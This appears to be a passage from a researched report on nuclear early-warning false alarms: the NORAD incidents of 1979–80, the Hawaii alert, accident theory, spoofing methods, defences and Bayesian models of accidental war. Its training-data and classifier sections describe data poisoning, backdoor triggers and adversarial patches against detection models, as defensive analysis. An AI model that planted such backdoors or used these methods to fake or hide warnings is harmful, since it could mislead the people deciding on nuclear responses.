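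To find the fault, NORAD then ran its system in its 3 June configuration. The error reappeared on the afternoon of 6 June, but the false warning also reached SAC and the Pentagon, and bomber crews again started their engines. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that officers contained this alarm without a threat assessment conference and that the emergency command aircraft did not move. NORAD switched to a backup computer.

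Investigators concluded that the chip was the cause, though some doubt remained. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the statement.

### Repairs and audits

Hart and Goldwater describe four main changes after the June alarms:

- **Message checking.** New programs traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the outgoing version matched the original data. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short code that the sender calculates from a message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a different result means that the message has changed on the way.
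- **A display of outgoing messages.** Until then, NORAD's command post had no way to see what its own system was sending to the others.
- **A new test message.** Line checks no longer resembled an attack warning. Any message that gave a number of missiles now set off an alarm at NORAD.
- **Comparison with the sensors.** SAC's duty officer had been under instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Now, in most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's report with data coming directly from the sensors.

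The last change reduces false alerts, but in a real attack it would use up some of the few minutes the bombers have to escape.

The General Accounting Office, the congressional audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also investigated. Its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, accepted that sensor false alarms could happen again, because no design can cover every exception. But it called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, and attributed them to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks of outgoing messages. By then the Air Force had set up a separate $16 million test facility to prevent another leak of test data.

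GAO found no evidence that the slow federal rules for buying computers, which Hart and Goldwater had criticised, had caused the failures. It traced the wider problems of NORAD's computer system to divided management and to a 1970 decision that NORAD must use standard military computers, which were unsuited to processing warnings in real time. The system had grown to 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and was five years behind schedule.

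Four years later, GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, told Congress that NORAD had dealt with the causes of these failures but that "false events have not stopped". In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985) also warned that NORAD and the other command posts processed data differently, so they could assess the same information differently. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980 but had resolved only about half of the differences. This made disagreement between command posts, one of the June clues, less useful, because officers who often see harmless disagreements have less reason to treat one as a sign of a fault. The Pentagon had promised replacement computers by 1987, but by 1985 it did not expect them before 1992.

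### The Hawaii alert, 2018

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state, and television and radio stations also carried it. No sensor had reported a missile. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, published the findings of its inquiry that April.

The false alert began with an unannounced drill at a change of shift. The night supervisor played the day staff a recording that imitated a call from the US Pacific Command. The recording included the word "exercise", but also the sentence "This is not a drill", which was not in the agency's script. The day supervisor had misunderstood the plan and was not there to oversee the drill. Other officers realised that it was an exercise, but one later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. He selected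 the live alert from a menu. The software showed the same confirmation prompt for live alerts as for tests, and he clicked "yes". The agency did not require a second person to approve the message.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:05 | The night supervisor starts the drill |
| 8:07 | The warning officer sends the live alert |
| 8:09 | The agency tells the governor that the alert is false |
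| 8:10 | Officials confirm with Pacific Command that there has been no launch |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:45 | The agency sends a correction to phones, televisions and radios |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the system from sending the alert to more phones, but people who had already received it were not notified that it was false. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, and its staff consulted federal officials before sending a correction. As a result, the full correction came 38 minutes after the alert, although officials had known almost from the start that the alert was false. The agency later wrote a template for corrections and required two people to approve an alert.

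Hawaii's system only warned civilians and had no connection to nuclear forces, but its false alarm is a well-documented case of an organisation that could issue a warning far faster than it could withdraw one. A milder form of this problem occurred in 1980, when the Pacific Command's aircraft took off after the alarm was over.

### Normal accidents and the case for human checks

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. This is likely when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators may not understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have little chance to intervene. Small faults can then combine and spread. Adding safeguards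 may not prevent this, because each one adds parts and connections that can also fail. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

The NORAD alarms fit the theory in several respects. The message that went wrong in June 1980 was a safeguard that NORAD used to check its lines. The search for the fault caused a second alarm, and an aircraft took off as a result of the conference that was supposed to end the first. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or if political tensions had been high. In his view, defence officials preferred blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape to admitting failings in their organisations. Odom had a related worry in June 1980, when he urged Brzezinski in *Missile Attack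 Warning System Deficiencies* to set up an outside commission because he believed the military could not be left to review the problems alone.

Officials drew a more reassuring lesson. Brown told Carter after the November alarm that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979) instructed diplomats to stress to NATO allies that human judgment could override malfunctions. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the false information and prevented any irrevocable reaction.

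Research on other dangerous technologies gives this view some support. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and letting the people closest to a problem make decisions. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory explains only a small share of accidents and does not define complexity and coupling clearly enough. GAO's findings also suggest that the NORAD failures were avoidable. A separate test computer would probably have prevented the November alarm, and NORAD had already asked for one.

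Perrow and Sagan have the stronger case on why false warnings keep occurring, and Bowsher's testimony that false events continued after the repairs supports them. Their critics can point out that people stopped every one of these warnings before it led to a launch, but three alarms (9 November, 3 June and 6 June) are too few to show how reliable those people were. Even if each alarm had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, all three would have ended safely about half the time.

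The June errors were also unusually easy to recognise. If the fault had sent every command post the same plausible numbers in a sensible order, officers would have had only one of their three clues, that no sensor had detected anything. Hart and Goldwater also noticed confusion in the command posts after officers had decided that the data were false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed erroneous data.

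## How an adversary could fake a warning

Officers recognised the June 1980 errors partly because the missile counts on their screens changed at random. Someone faking an attack would choose plausible numbers. This would be a form of spoofing, which means deliberately feeding a false signal to a sensor, a data link or a classifier (software that sorts inputs into categories). Spoofing can invent an attack or hide a real one. No one is publicly known to have spoofed a nuclear warning system into reporting an attack, so the evidence comes from older military deceptions, hacks of civilian alert systems and laboratory experiments, most of which deal with hiding things.

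### False echoes and decoys

A transmitter that picks up a radar's pulse and sends back a copy can make the radar register an object that does not exist. The CIA did this in the early 1960s, in a project called Palladium, to learn how sensitive the targeted radars were. Eugene Poteat, an engineer on the project, later wrote that a team on a ship made Cuban radars track an imaginary aircraft, and that Cuban fighters went up to intercept it.

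Faking a missile attack this way would be harder. The transmitter would have to be in the radar's beam and imitate a missile's speed and path, and the infrared satellites would still detect no launch. To deceive the satellites as well, an adversary would need a heat source that climbs and accelerates for several minutes, which in practice means a rocket. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 set off an alarm by accident, but no country is known to have launched one to fake an attack. The satellites would also show where the rocket came from, although a launch from a ship would be harder to attribute. Some missiles carry decoys, such as balloons, to confuse defences, but these can only make a real attack look larger.

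### Navigation and timing signals

Receivers for GPS and similar systems calculate position and time from faint radio signals, and a stronger counterfeit signal can override the real one. Pilots and ship crews near war zones, including the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean, have had receivers show them many kilometres from their true positions. In a 2013 experiment, a University of Texas team used counterfeit GPS signals to steer a yacht off course without setting off its alarms.

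Sensors need a shared clock so that computers can combine their reports, and an adversary might try to disrupt it by forging time signals. Any effect on nuclear warning is conjecture. A long-range missile coasts at roughly seven kilometres per second, so a clock error of one second would shift its track by about seven kilometres. Two sensors might then seem to disagree about the same missile, or the predicted point of impact might move, but the error would not create a false missile track. Military receivers can also use encrypted signals, which an outsider cannot forge but may be able to record and rebroadcast.

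### Data links and software

An intruder inside the computers could fake a warning without deceiving a sensor. The simulated attack of November 1979 reached live screens by accident, and an intruder could produce similar displays by deliberately injecting false data. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) also warn in *Prove It Before You Use It* that an adversary could hide malicious code in components before the military buys them. Such code could compromise even equipment with no network connection.

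An adversary has many possible entry points, and the number may be growing. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and many networks outside the nuclear enterprise feed into it or could. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the military is only now replacing many analogue NC3 components with digital ones, which brings new weaknesses in software, radio links and supply chains.

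States have attacked well-protected military and nuclear facilities through their computers. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges as proof that cyberweapons can do physical damage. Stuxnet, the program used, also showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings while the centrifuges were failing. It falsified sensor data to hide an attack, and the idea that hackers could also fake a nuclear attack is conjecture. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator, raise that possibility in NTI's *Three Steps to Avert an Accidental Nuclear War*, where they warn that hackers could insert a false warning and blame an innocent country.

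Hackers have already sent fake nuclear warnings to the public. On 1 November 2026 they took over Air Alert, an app with 6.6 million active users that warns Ukrainians of Russian missiles and drones. The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) puts the first false messages at about 10:48 p.m. These warned of radiation, street fighting in Kyiv and a strike by the Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. About three hours later, other hackers used the Russian emergency ministry's app to announce that nuclear warheads were heading for targets across Russia. *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a previously unknown group claimed the first attack and a Kyiv-based group claimed the second.

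Neither deception lasted long. AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026) reports that the messages in Ukraine were in Russian, although official communications there must be in Ukrainian. The air force soon denied them. The Russian message contained profanities and called the country's regions "swamps". Sirens and other alert channels kept working in both countries, and Kyiv residents told reporters they had stayed calm.

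In separate hacks in 2023, intruders broadcast false missile warnings on Russian commercial radio and sent a fake nuclear warning through an Israeli rocket-alert app. These cases show that some people are willing to fake a warning of nuclear attack. They provide little evidence about whether anyone could get into a nuclear warning network, because public apps, unlike such networks, have to accept connections from millions of phones.

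### Training data

Data poisoning means altering the examples a machine-learning model is trained on to change what it learns. It can make the model generally worse, or it can plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears. In a 2017 experiment, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg trained a road-sign detector on data that included altered stop signs. It recognised ordinary signs but usually classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign.

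Nobody has publicly reported the poisoning of a missile-warning model, but Falcone and colleagues consider it a risk. They note that real launches are so rare that developers would have to train such a model partly on simulations. Those simulations rely on intelligence about the adversary's missiles, and that intelligence may be wrong.

An adversary might not need to hack anything to influence the training data, because it chooses how to fly its own test missiles. In principle, it could hide a real attack by making its tests look different from one, so that the model learns the wrong pattern. A backdoor that produced false alarms, however, would require access to the training data and a way to present the trigger to the sensor later.

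### Inputs that mislead a classifier

An adversary can also change the model's inputs instead of the model itself. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce a wrong output, often through changes that a person would barely notice. The attack is easiest with full knowledge of the model, because the attacker can then calculate which changes will affect the output most. Without that knowledge, the attacker can design the changes using a substitute model, and they may also work on the real one.

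Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, came closest to manufacturing false alarms. They attacked a model that finds ships in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which a moving radar builds by combining many echoes. They knew everything about the model and used the ships' true positions to place a faint pattern over part of each image. In 100 test images, false detections rose from about 4 to about 102, and the share of ships the model missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent. The pattern also weakened other models. The researchers suggest that a jammer could produce the same effect on a real radar, but they altered only digital images.

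In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated placing metal corner reflectors on and around military vehicles to make a classifier mistake one type of vehicle for another. The reflectors send a strong echo back to a radar. The table shows the share of previously correct classifications that became wrong.

| Reflectors and the attacker's knowledge | Classifications that became wrong |
|---|---|
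| Four, in random positions | 7.4% |
| Three, in calculated positions, viewing angle unknown | 40.7% |
| Four, in calculated positions, viewing angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight, in calculated positions, viewing angle unknown | 82.2% |
| One, in a calculated position, viewing angle known exactly | up to 99.2% |

Placing reflectors at random achieved little. The attacker needed a copy of the model, or a similar model, and accurate details of the radar to calculate good positions. Lemeire and colleagues add that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a synthetic aperture radar system.

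Adversarial attacks that work in simulation are often less effective in physical tests. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed decals designed to hide vehicles from models that analyse aerial images, two of which they had full knowledge of. They stuck the decals on two toy-sized vehicles and photographed them at distances equivalent to heights of about 12 to 49 metres. A decal worked once at the closest range, but all 21 trials at heights that the simulation had also covered failed. With so few trials, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent, so the test does not rule out the 12.1 per cent that the simulation had predicted.

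In their simulations, such an attack also weakened quickly with distance. Against one model, the success rate fell from 69 per cent at 19–30 metres to less than 4 per cent at 50–63 metres. For models that draw boxes around objects, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that patterns laid around a car worked best in digital tests, while a pattern on its roof worked best outdoors. Digital tests may therefore mislead researchers about which attack is most dangerous, yet according to *ColorFD* (2026), researchers still test physical attacks mainly digitally.

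*AdvDyn* (2026) explains that printed colours do not affect a thermal sensor as they do a camera, because the sensor registers the heat an object gives off. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) describes attackers changing an object's heat pattern with light bulbs, heating films and insulating materials. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) made models misread traffic signs using an infrared flashlight and a transparent film, with equipment costing less than $50. This attack relied on reflected near-infrared light, which is just beyond the visible range, so it would not imitate a hot object.

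None of these experiments used a model that detects missile launches. Their models worked with shapes that covered many pixels, often at close range, whereas a missile appeared in Defense Support Program satellite data only as a moving bright spot with no visible shape. A pattern on the ground would be far too small to register. An attacker would have to control the spot's brightness and movement from one sweep to the next, which again is close to launching a rocket.

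Strategic intelligence is a more realistic target. Analysts could use image classifiers to count missile launchers or ships leaving port, and false detections might suggest that a country was preparing for war. These could make leaders more willing to believe an attack warning, though they would not produce one themselves.

### Forged video and messages

An adversary can influence leaders with forged media without tampering with a sensor or classifier. Deepfakes are convincing fake videos, images or recordings, usually made with AI. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) warned that nearly anyone in a conflict could now produce realistic audio, video and text of the other side's leaders. Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) that a deepfake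 could persuade a leader that a nuclear first strike had begun.

Dumbacher argues that officials checking a warning would look at satellite data, but might also consult recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news, all of which an adversary can forge. She warns that deceiving a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous, because a president can order a launch alone. Donald Trump and his advisers use social media directly and have reposted deepfakes, so a forgery can reach a president without passing through an intelligence agency. Dumbacher thinks a fake video might lead an American leader to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

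Forgers have already targeted wartime audiences and diplomats. A 2022 deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and a 2023 deepfake showed Vladimir Putin declaring a full mobilisation. The Lowy Institute reports that someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to seek information from his counterparts, and that AI-generated half-truths spread during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Polina Sinovets argues that Russian disinformation in October 2022, including deepfakes, about a "dirty bomb" (ordinary explosives used to scatter radioactive material) risked a war with NATO, according to a summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

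No forgery in these cases led a government to believe that a nuclear attack was under way, and there are good reasons to doubt that one could do so alone. A video cannot make a satellite register a plume. Officers in 1979 and 1980 dismissed missiles shown on their own displays because no sensor had detected a launch, and they would have at least as much reason to dismiss a clip from the internet. The government whose leader appears in the forgery can also deny it, as Ukraine's air force did with the app messages. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues more broadly that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision.

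A forgery would be more dangerous alongside a real event that leaders already found ambiguous. The forger would not have to cause the event, since countries often announce missile tests and exercises in advance. A fake speech released during one of them could make something the sensors had correctly detected seem threatening. The forger would still need luck, because the deception would have to reach the right people within minutes and go unexposed until they decided. A large volume of information may help the forger. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could swamp decision-makers with information in a crisis, leaving them less time to check any one item.

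Officials sometimes act on false material before checking it. In the spring of 2026, American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report containing a chatbot's mistake, according to nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Nobody had planted the error, and officials found it just before the operation. They had far more time to check than they would during a missile attack.

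### Who would want a false alarm

Falcone and colleagues argue that a major nuclear power would usually rather hide a real attack than fake one. Hiding a first strike would leave the other side less time to respond, while faking one might provoke real retaliation. A weaker state or a terrorist group has more reason to fake an attack, because doing so might start a war between two other countries, which strategists call a catalytic war.

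This argument is convincing for a fake all-out attack, but a state might want a smaller false alarm for other reasons. It might want to see how the other side reacts, as the CIA did in Cuba, or to make people distrust a warning system or switch it off before a real attack. When hackers took over Air Alert, its developers temporarily suspended the service while Ukrainian authorities were expecting another large Russian strike. There is no evidence that the hackers intended this, and other alerts kept working. Still, the false alarm deprived people of one source of real warnings, and a state could use the same method to help conceal an attack.

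Another weakness in the argument about third parties is that those with the strongest motive may lack the means. A convincing fake would probably have to appear in several separate systems at once. A terrorist group is unlikely to manage that, and the states with the most capable hackers are often those that a nuclear war would destroy. The most plausible culprit would be a state with skilled hackers and an interest in a war between two others. Few governments are likely to gamble that nobody would trace the deception and that the war would not reach their own territory.

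It would be hard to identify who sent a fake warning. After the app hacks of November 2026, Ukraine's air force blamed Russia, but Reuters could not verify who was responsible for either attack. Antoniuk describes the second hack as retaliation for the first. If so, a group that calls itself independent answered one fake nuclear warning with another within hours, perhaps without any government deciding on it.

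### Defences and their limits

Authentication protects messages travelling between computers. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver checks it. A similar check in NORAD's 1980 repairs used no secret key, so it could catch accidental changes but not an intruder who changed the message and recalculated the code. Even a strong code proves only who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. If someone has deceived the sensor or taken over the sending computer, the false report will carry a valid code. Governments could sign their leaders' videos in the same way, but a missing signature would not prove that a video was fake, because most genuine footage has none.

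Computers can also check whether a report is physically possible. A missile's path has to fit the laws of motion, and two satellites that detect it from different positions should agree on where it is. These checks would expose a crude fake, but not a good simulation, which is designed to obey the same laws, or a real rocket launched to cause alarm. Strict checks might also reject an unfamiliar but real missile. Operators need the underlying data to make such checks themselves. Falcone and colleagues imagine a future system that shows a sergeant the software's conclusion but not the readings behind it.

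Dual phenomenology means comparing different kinds of sensor, so an adversary has to fake the same attack on each kind. This is probably the greatest obstacle to faking an attack, but one deception can sometimes fool two kinds of sensor. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a coloured patch that misled visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time, because its colours also affected how warm its surface became. The patch worked best at viewing angles of up to about 50 degrees. Comparison also fails if an intruder controls the software that merges the sensors' reports.

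In adversarial testing, a friendly team attacks the system before an enemy does. Zimmer and colleagues built a defence against their own infrared attack that scored up to 99 per cent on a measure combining how many attacks it caught and how often its alarms were right. That score is little evidence of how the defence would perform against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that decals made with printable colours and coarse patterns may be harder for some defences to find than the patterns researchers usually test. Developers of warning systems also cannot compare a fake with data from a real nuclear missile attack.

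Dumbacher mainly proposes keeping AI out of early warning and controlling what information reaches decision-makers. She wants crisis conferences to consider only verified, unaltered data, and intelligence agencies to record where AI-derived information came from. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, already labels machine-generated reports. Such labels can help an official reading an agency's report, but they would not help a president watching an unlabelled video on a phone.

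## How likely an attack is after one alarm

The chance that an attack warning is correct depends on how accurate the system is and on the base rate, meaning how often attacks occur. If attacks are extremely rare, most alarms will be false even when the system is very accurate.

Doctors meet the same problem in cancer screening, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a well-known example. Suppose 1 per cent of screened women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 per cent of cancers and clears 90 per cent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. Only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or about 7 per cent, have cancer. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when people judge such a result by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is.

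### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply it to attack warning in terms of odds:

odds of an attack after the alarm = odds of an attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of an alarm if there is an attack divided by the probability of an alarm if there is no attack. In the mammogram example, the odds before the test are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8. Multiplying them gives odds of 8 to 99 after a positive test.

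For a warning system, consider a short period such as an hour. The probability of an attack in that hour is the attack rate multiplied by the length of the period, and the probability of a false alarm is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the same length. The length cancels out, which leaves a simple approximation:

odds that the alarm is real = detection probability × attack rate ÷ false-alarm rate

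Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of attacks, an attack occurs once in a thousand years, and the system produces 2.5 serious false alarms a year, close to the rate of American threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980. The odds that a given alarm is real are then 0.99 × 0.001 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.0004, which is a chance of about 1 in 2,500.

Perfect detection would hardly change this figure. Reducing false alarms to one every ten years would raise it to about 1 in 100. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, the system would have to raise fewer than about one false alarm every thousand years. Astronomers set a comparable standard for a network that gives early warning of exploding stars. According to *SNEWS*, they decided to accept one false alarm per century, weighing sensitivity against wasted resources and lost credibility.

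### What a crisis changes

If a crisis raises the expected attack rate to one a year while the system stays the same, the odds that an alarm is real become 0.99 × 1 ÷ 2.5, or about 0.4, which is a probability of about 28 per cent. At that rate, the chance of an attack during a thirteen-day crisis is about 3.5 per cent. The alarm is still probably false, but it is about 700 times more likely to be real than the same alarm in the calm example.

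The calculation also assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same. In a crisis, it could rise because of extra flights and missile movements, or because commanders ask for reports on weaker evidence. If there were ten false alarms a year, the chance that any given alarm was real would fall to about 9 per cent.

In practice, strategic intelligence supplies much of the information about the base rate. According to Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. During a crisis, intelligence could already be positive, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor might be enough to justify high confidence. In the illustration, NORAD would then be expressing high confidence in an attack that had a 28 per cent chance of being real.

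The two sides may also disagree about whether there is a crisis. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett cites Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders temporarily mistook for cover for a nuclear strike. A country in NATO's position might not realise that its exercise had made the other side more likely to believe a false alarm.

### The detection curve

The detection curve, or receiver operating characteristic, plots the share of attacks detected against the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. Each point on the curve corresponds to one alarm threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks.

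The table uses the same invented scoring software as before, in which harmless events averaged 50 points and real launches averaged 80. It also includes a better sensor, which raises the average for real launches to 90. The likelihood ratio is the number by which an alarm multiplies the odds of a real launch.

| Alarm threshold | Harmless events that set off an alarm | Launches detected, original sensor | Likelihood ratio | Launches detected, better sensor | Likelihood ratio |
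|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16% | 98% | 6 | 99.9% | 6 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 84% | 37 | 98% | 43 |
| 80 | 0.13% | 50% | 370 | 84% | 620 |

With the original sensor, raising the threshold from 60 to 80 makes each alarm about sixty times stronger as evidence, but the system misses half of all launches. The better sensor produces fewer false alarms at any given detection rate. For example, at a threshold of 80, it detects as many launches as the original sensor did at 70, with about one-seventeenth of the false alarms.

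*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes supporters' argument that AI could bring this kind of improvement to early warning, reducing both false alarms and missed attacks by processing large amounts of data quickly. A model that only flags more events would not achieve this, because it would move along the old curve, missing fewer attacks but raising more false alarms.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, how two countries' thresholds for responding to a warning can affect each other. If one country fears an attack, it may decide to respond on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. The other country then has more reason to fear an attack and may lower its own threshold. The base rate of attack that each country faces therefore includes the chance that the other will respond to a false alarm.

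Both countries could be safer if they agreed to demand stronger evidence, but such an agreement would be hard to enforce. The threshold depends partly on how long leaders are willing to wait in an emergency, which outsiders cannot inspect. Schelling suggested that the richer side might instead pay to improve the other's warning system, but he found that some technical improvements could lead countries to accept more false alarms.

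### How sure a leader would have to be

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an attack is real, but a leader also needs to know how high that probability must be to justify a launch. Call the probability p, and suppose the choice is between launching and waiting. Two losses matter:

- **A** is the added loss from launching on a false alarm, compared with waiting. It is the harm of starting a nuclear war when nobody has attacked.
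- **B** is the added loss from waiting during a real attack, compared with launching.

A launch is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected added loss is (1 − p) × A. Waiting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected added loss is p × B. Launching is the better choice only if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

p > A ÷ (A + B)

Schelling used the same comparison in odds form, dividing the harm of wrongly attacking by the harm of wrongly failing to attack. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes an equivalent rule for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a doctor who treats at a 5 per cent probability of disease implies that leaving the disease untreated would be 19 times worse than treating a healthy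 person. The threshold rises with the harm of the treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

B includes only what a prompt launch would save, which might be missiles still in their silos, the ability to send orders before the command system is destroyed, or lives that the enemy's remaining weapons would otherwise take. It is easy to overestimate B by counting all the deaths that the incoming attack would cause, but a retaliatory launch cannot stop missiles already in flight. The table sets A at 100 in invented units.

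| Added loss from waiting during a real attack (B) | Probability needed to justify a launch |
|---|---|
| 400 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 1 | 99% |

The 28 per cent chance in the crisis example would justify a launch only if B were more than about 2.5 times A. In the calm example, B would have to be more than 2,500 times A.

Survivable forces make B smaller. If a country has enough submarines at sea to retaliate after an attack, and can still send them orders, its leader loses little by waiting and should be close to certain before launching. Schelling argued that if both sides had such forces, neither would be strongly tempted to strike first, so both would have less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. Survivable forces would therefore lower the base rate and raise the threshold. A country with few submarines or a fragile command system has a larger B, and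 its leader might reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Supporters of prompt launch can reply that being ready to launch deters attacks, and planners should count that benefit when they choose a policy. But a leader deciding whether to launch cannot prevent an attack that has already begun, and deterrence does not reduce the harm of launching on a false alarm.

The rule also explains why officers can reasonably prepare forces on much weaker evidence than they would need to fire them. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines in response to a false alarm. This did little harm, whereas waiting during a real attack could have meant losing the bombers. The preparations still carried some risk, because the other side might have noticed them and become alarmed.

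The simple formula treats the decision as final, but early in an alert, leaders can expect more evidence within minutes. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst's choice of when to warn, which must balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one and leave enough time to respond. For a nuclear launch, the loss from waiting another minute may be tiny at first and grow only as the last chance to launch approaches.

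### A model of accidental war

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to estimate how often US or Russian leaders would launch in response to a false alarm. This is different from the probability that a given alarm is real. The estimates here come from the preprint of their article.

They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In one branch, a serious false alarm occurs in a calm period, officers escalate it to a missile attack conference, and leaders decide to launch. All three steps must happen, so the model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the probabilities of the other two steps. It adds the rates of separate routes to war.

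In the model, false alarms follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is x a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x). If the average is two, the chance is about 86 per cent.

For crises, the model also includes minor alarms that officers cannot resolve before leaders must decide whether to respond. Blair had written that NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, and Barrett and colleagues treated unresolved alarms the same way. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm remains unresolved is e^(−w/y). With an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, about 1 per cent of alarms would remain unresolved if a Russian leader had 16 minutes to respond to apparent land-based missiles.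 In the model, that leader would have almost no time to respond to missiles from a nearby submarine, so nearly every alarm would remain unresolved.

The main inputs were:

- **Crises.** The yearly chance of a crisis was between 0 and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years. A crisis lasted 13 to 30 days.
- **False alarms.** The rates came from American conference counts for 1977 to 1983.
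- **Leaders' decisions.** If a false alarm reached a missile attack conference in a calm period, the average chance of a launch was one in three. In a crisis, the model allowed any chance from 0 to 100 per cent, with an average of one in two.

The model also allowed for a terrorist nuclear attack that looked like an attack by the other country, but this added little to the total risk. A computer drew 10,000 combinations of possible values, which gave an average estimate of a 2 per cent chance of accidental war each year and a median of 0.9 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in a calm period, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

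The study also tested two remedies. The first, keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast, would give that country's leaders more time to resolve an alarm. The second was taking forces off alert half the time, on the assumption that forces off alert would never launch on a false alarm. The table gives the median yearly chance of accidental war when launches are possible in both calm and crisis.

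| Remedy | Neither country adopts it | One country adopts it | Both adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines kept at a distance | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Forces off alert half the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

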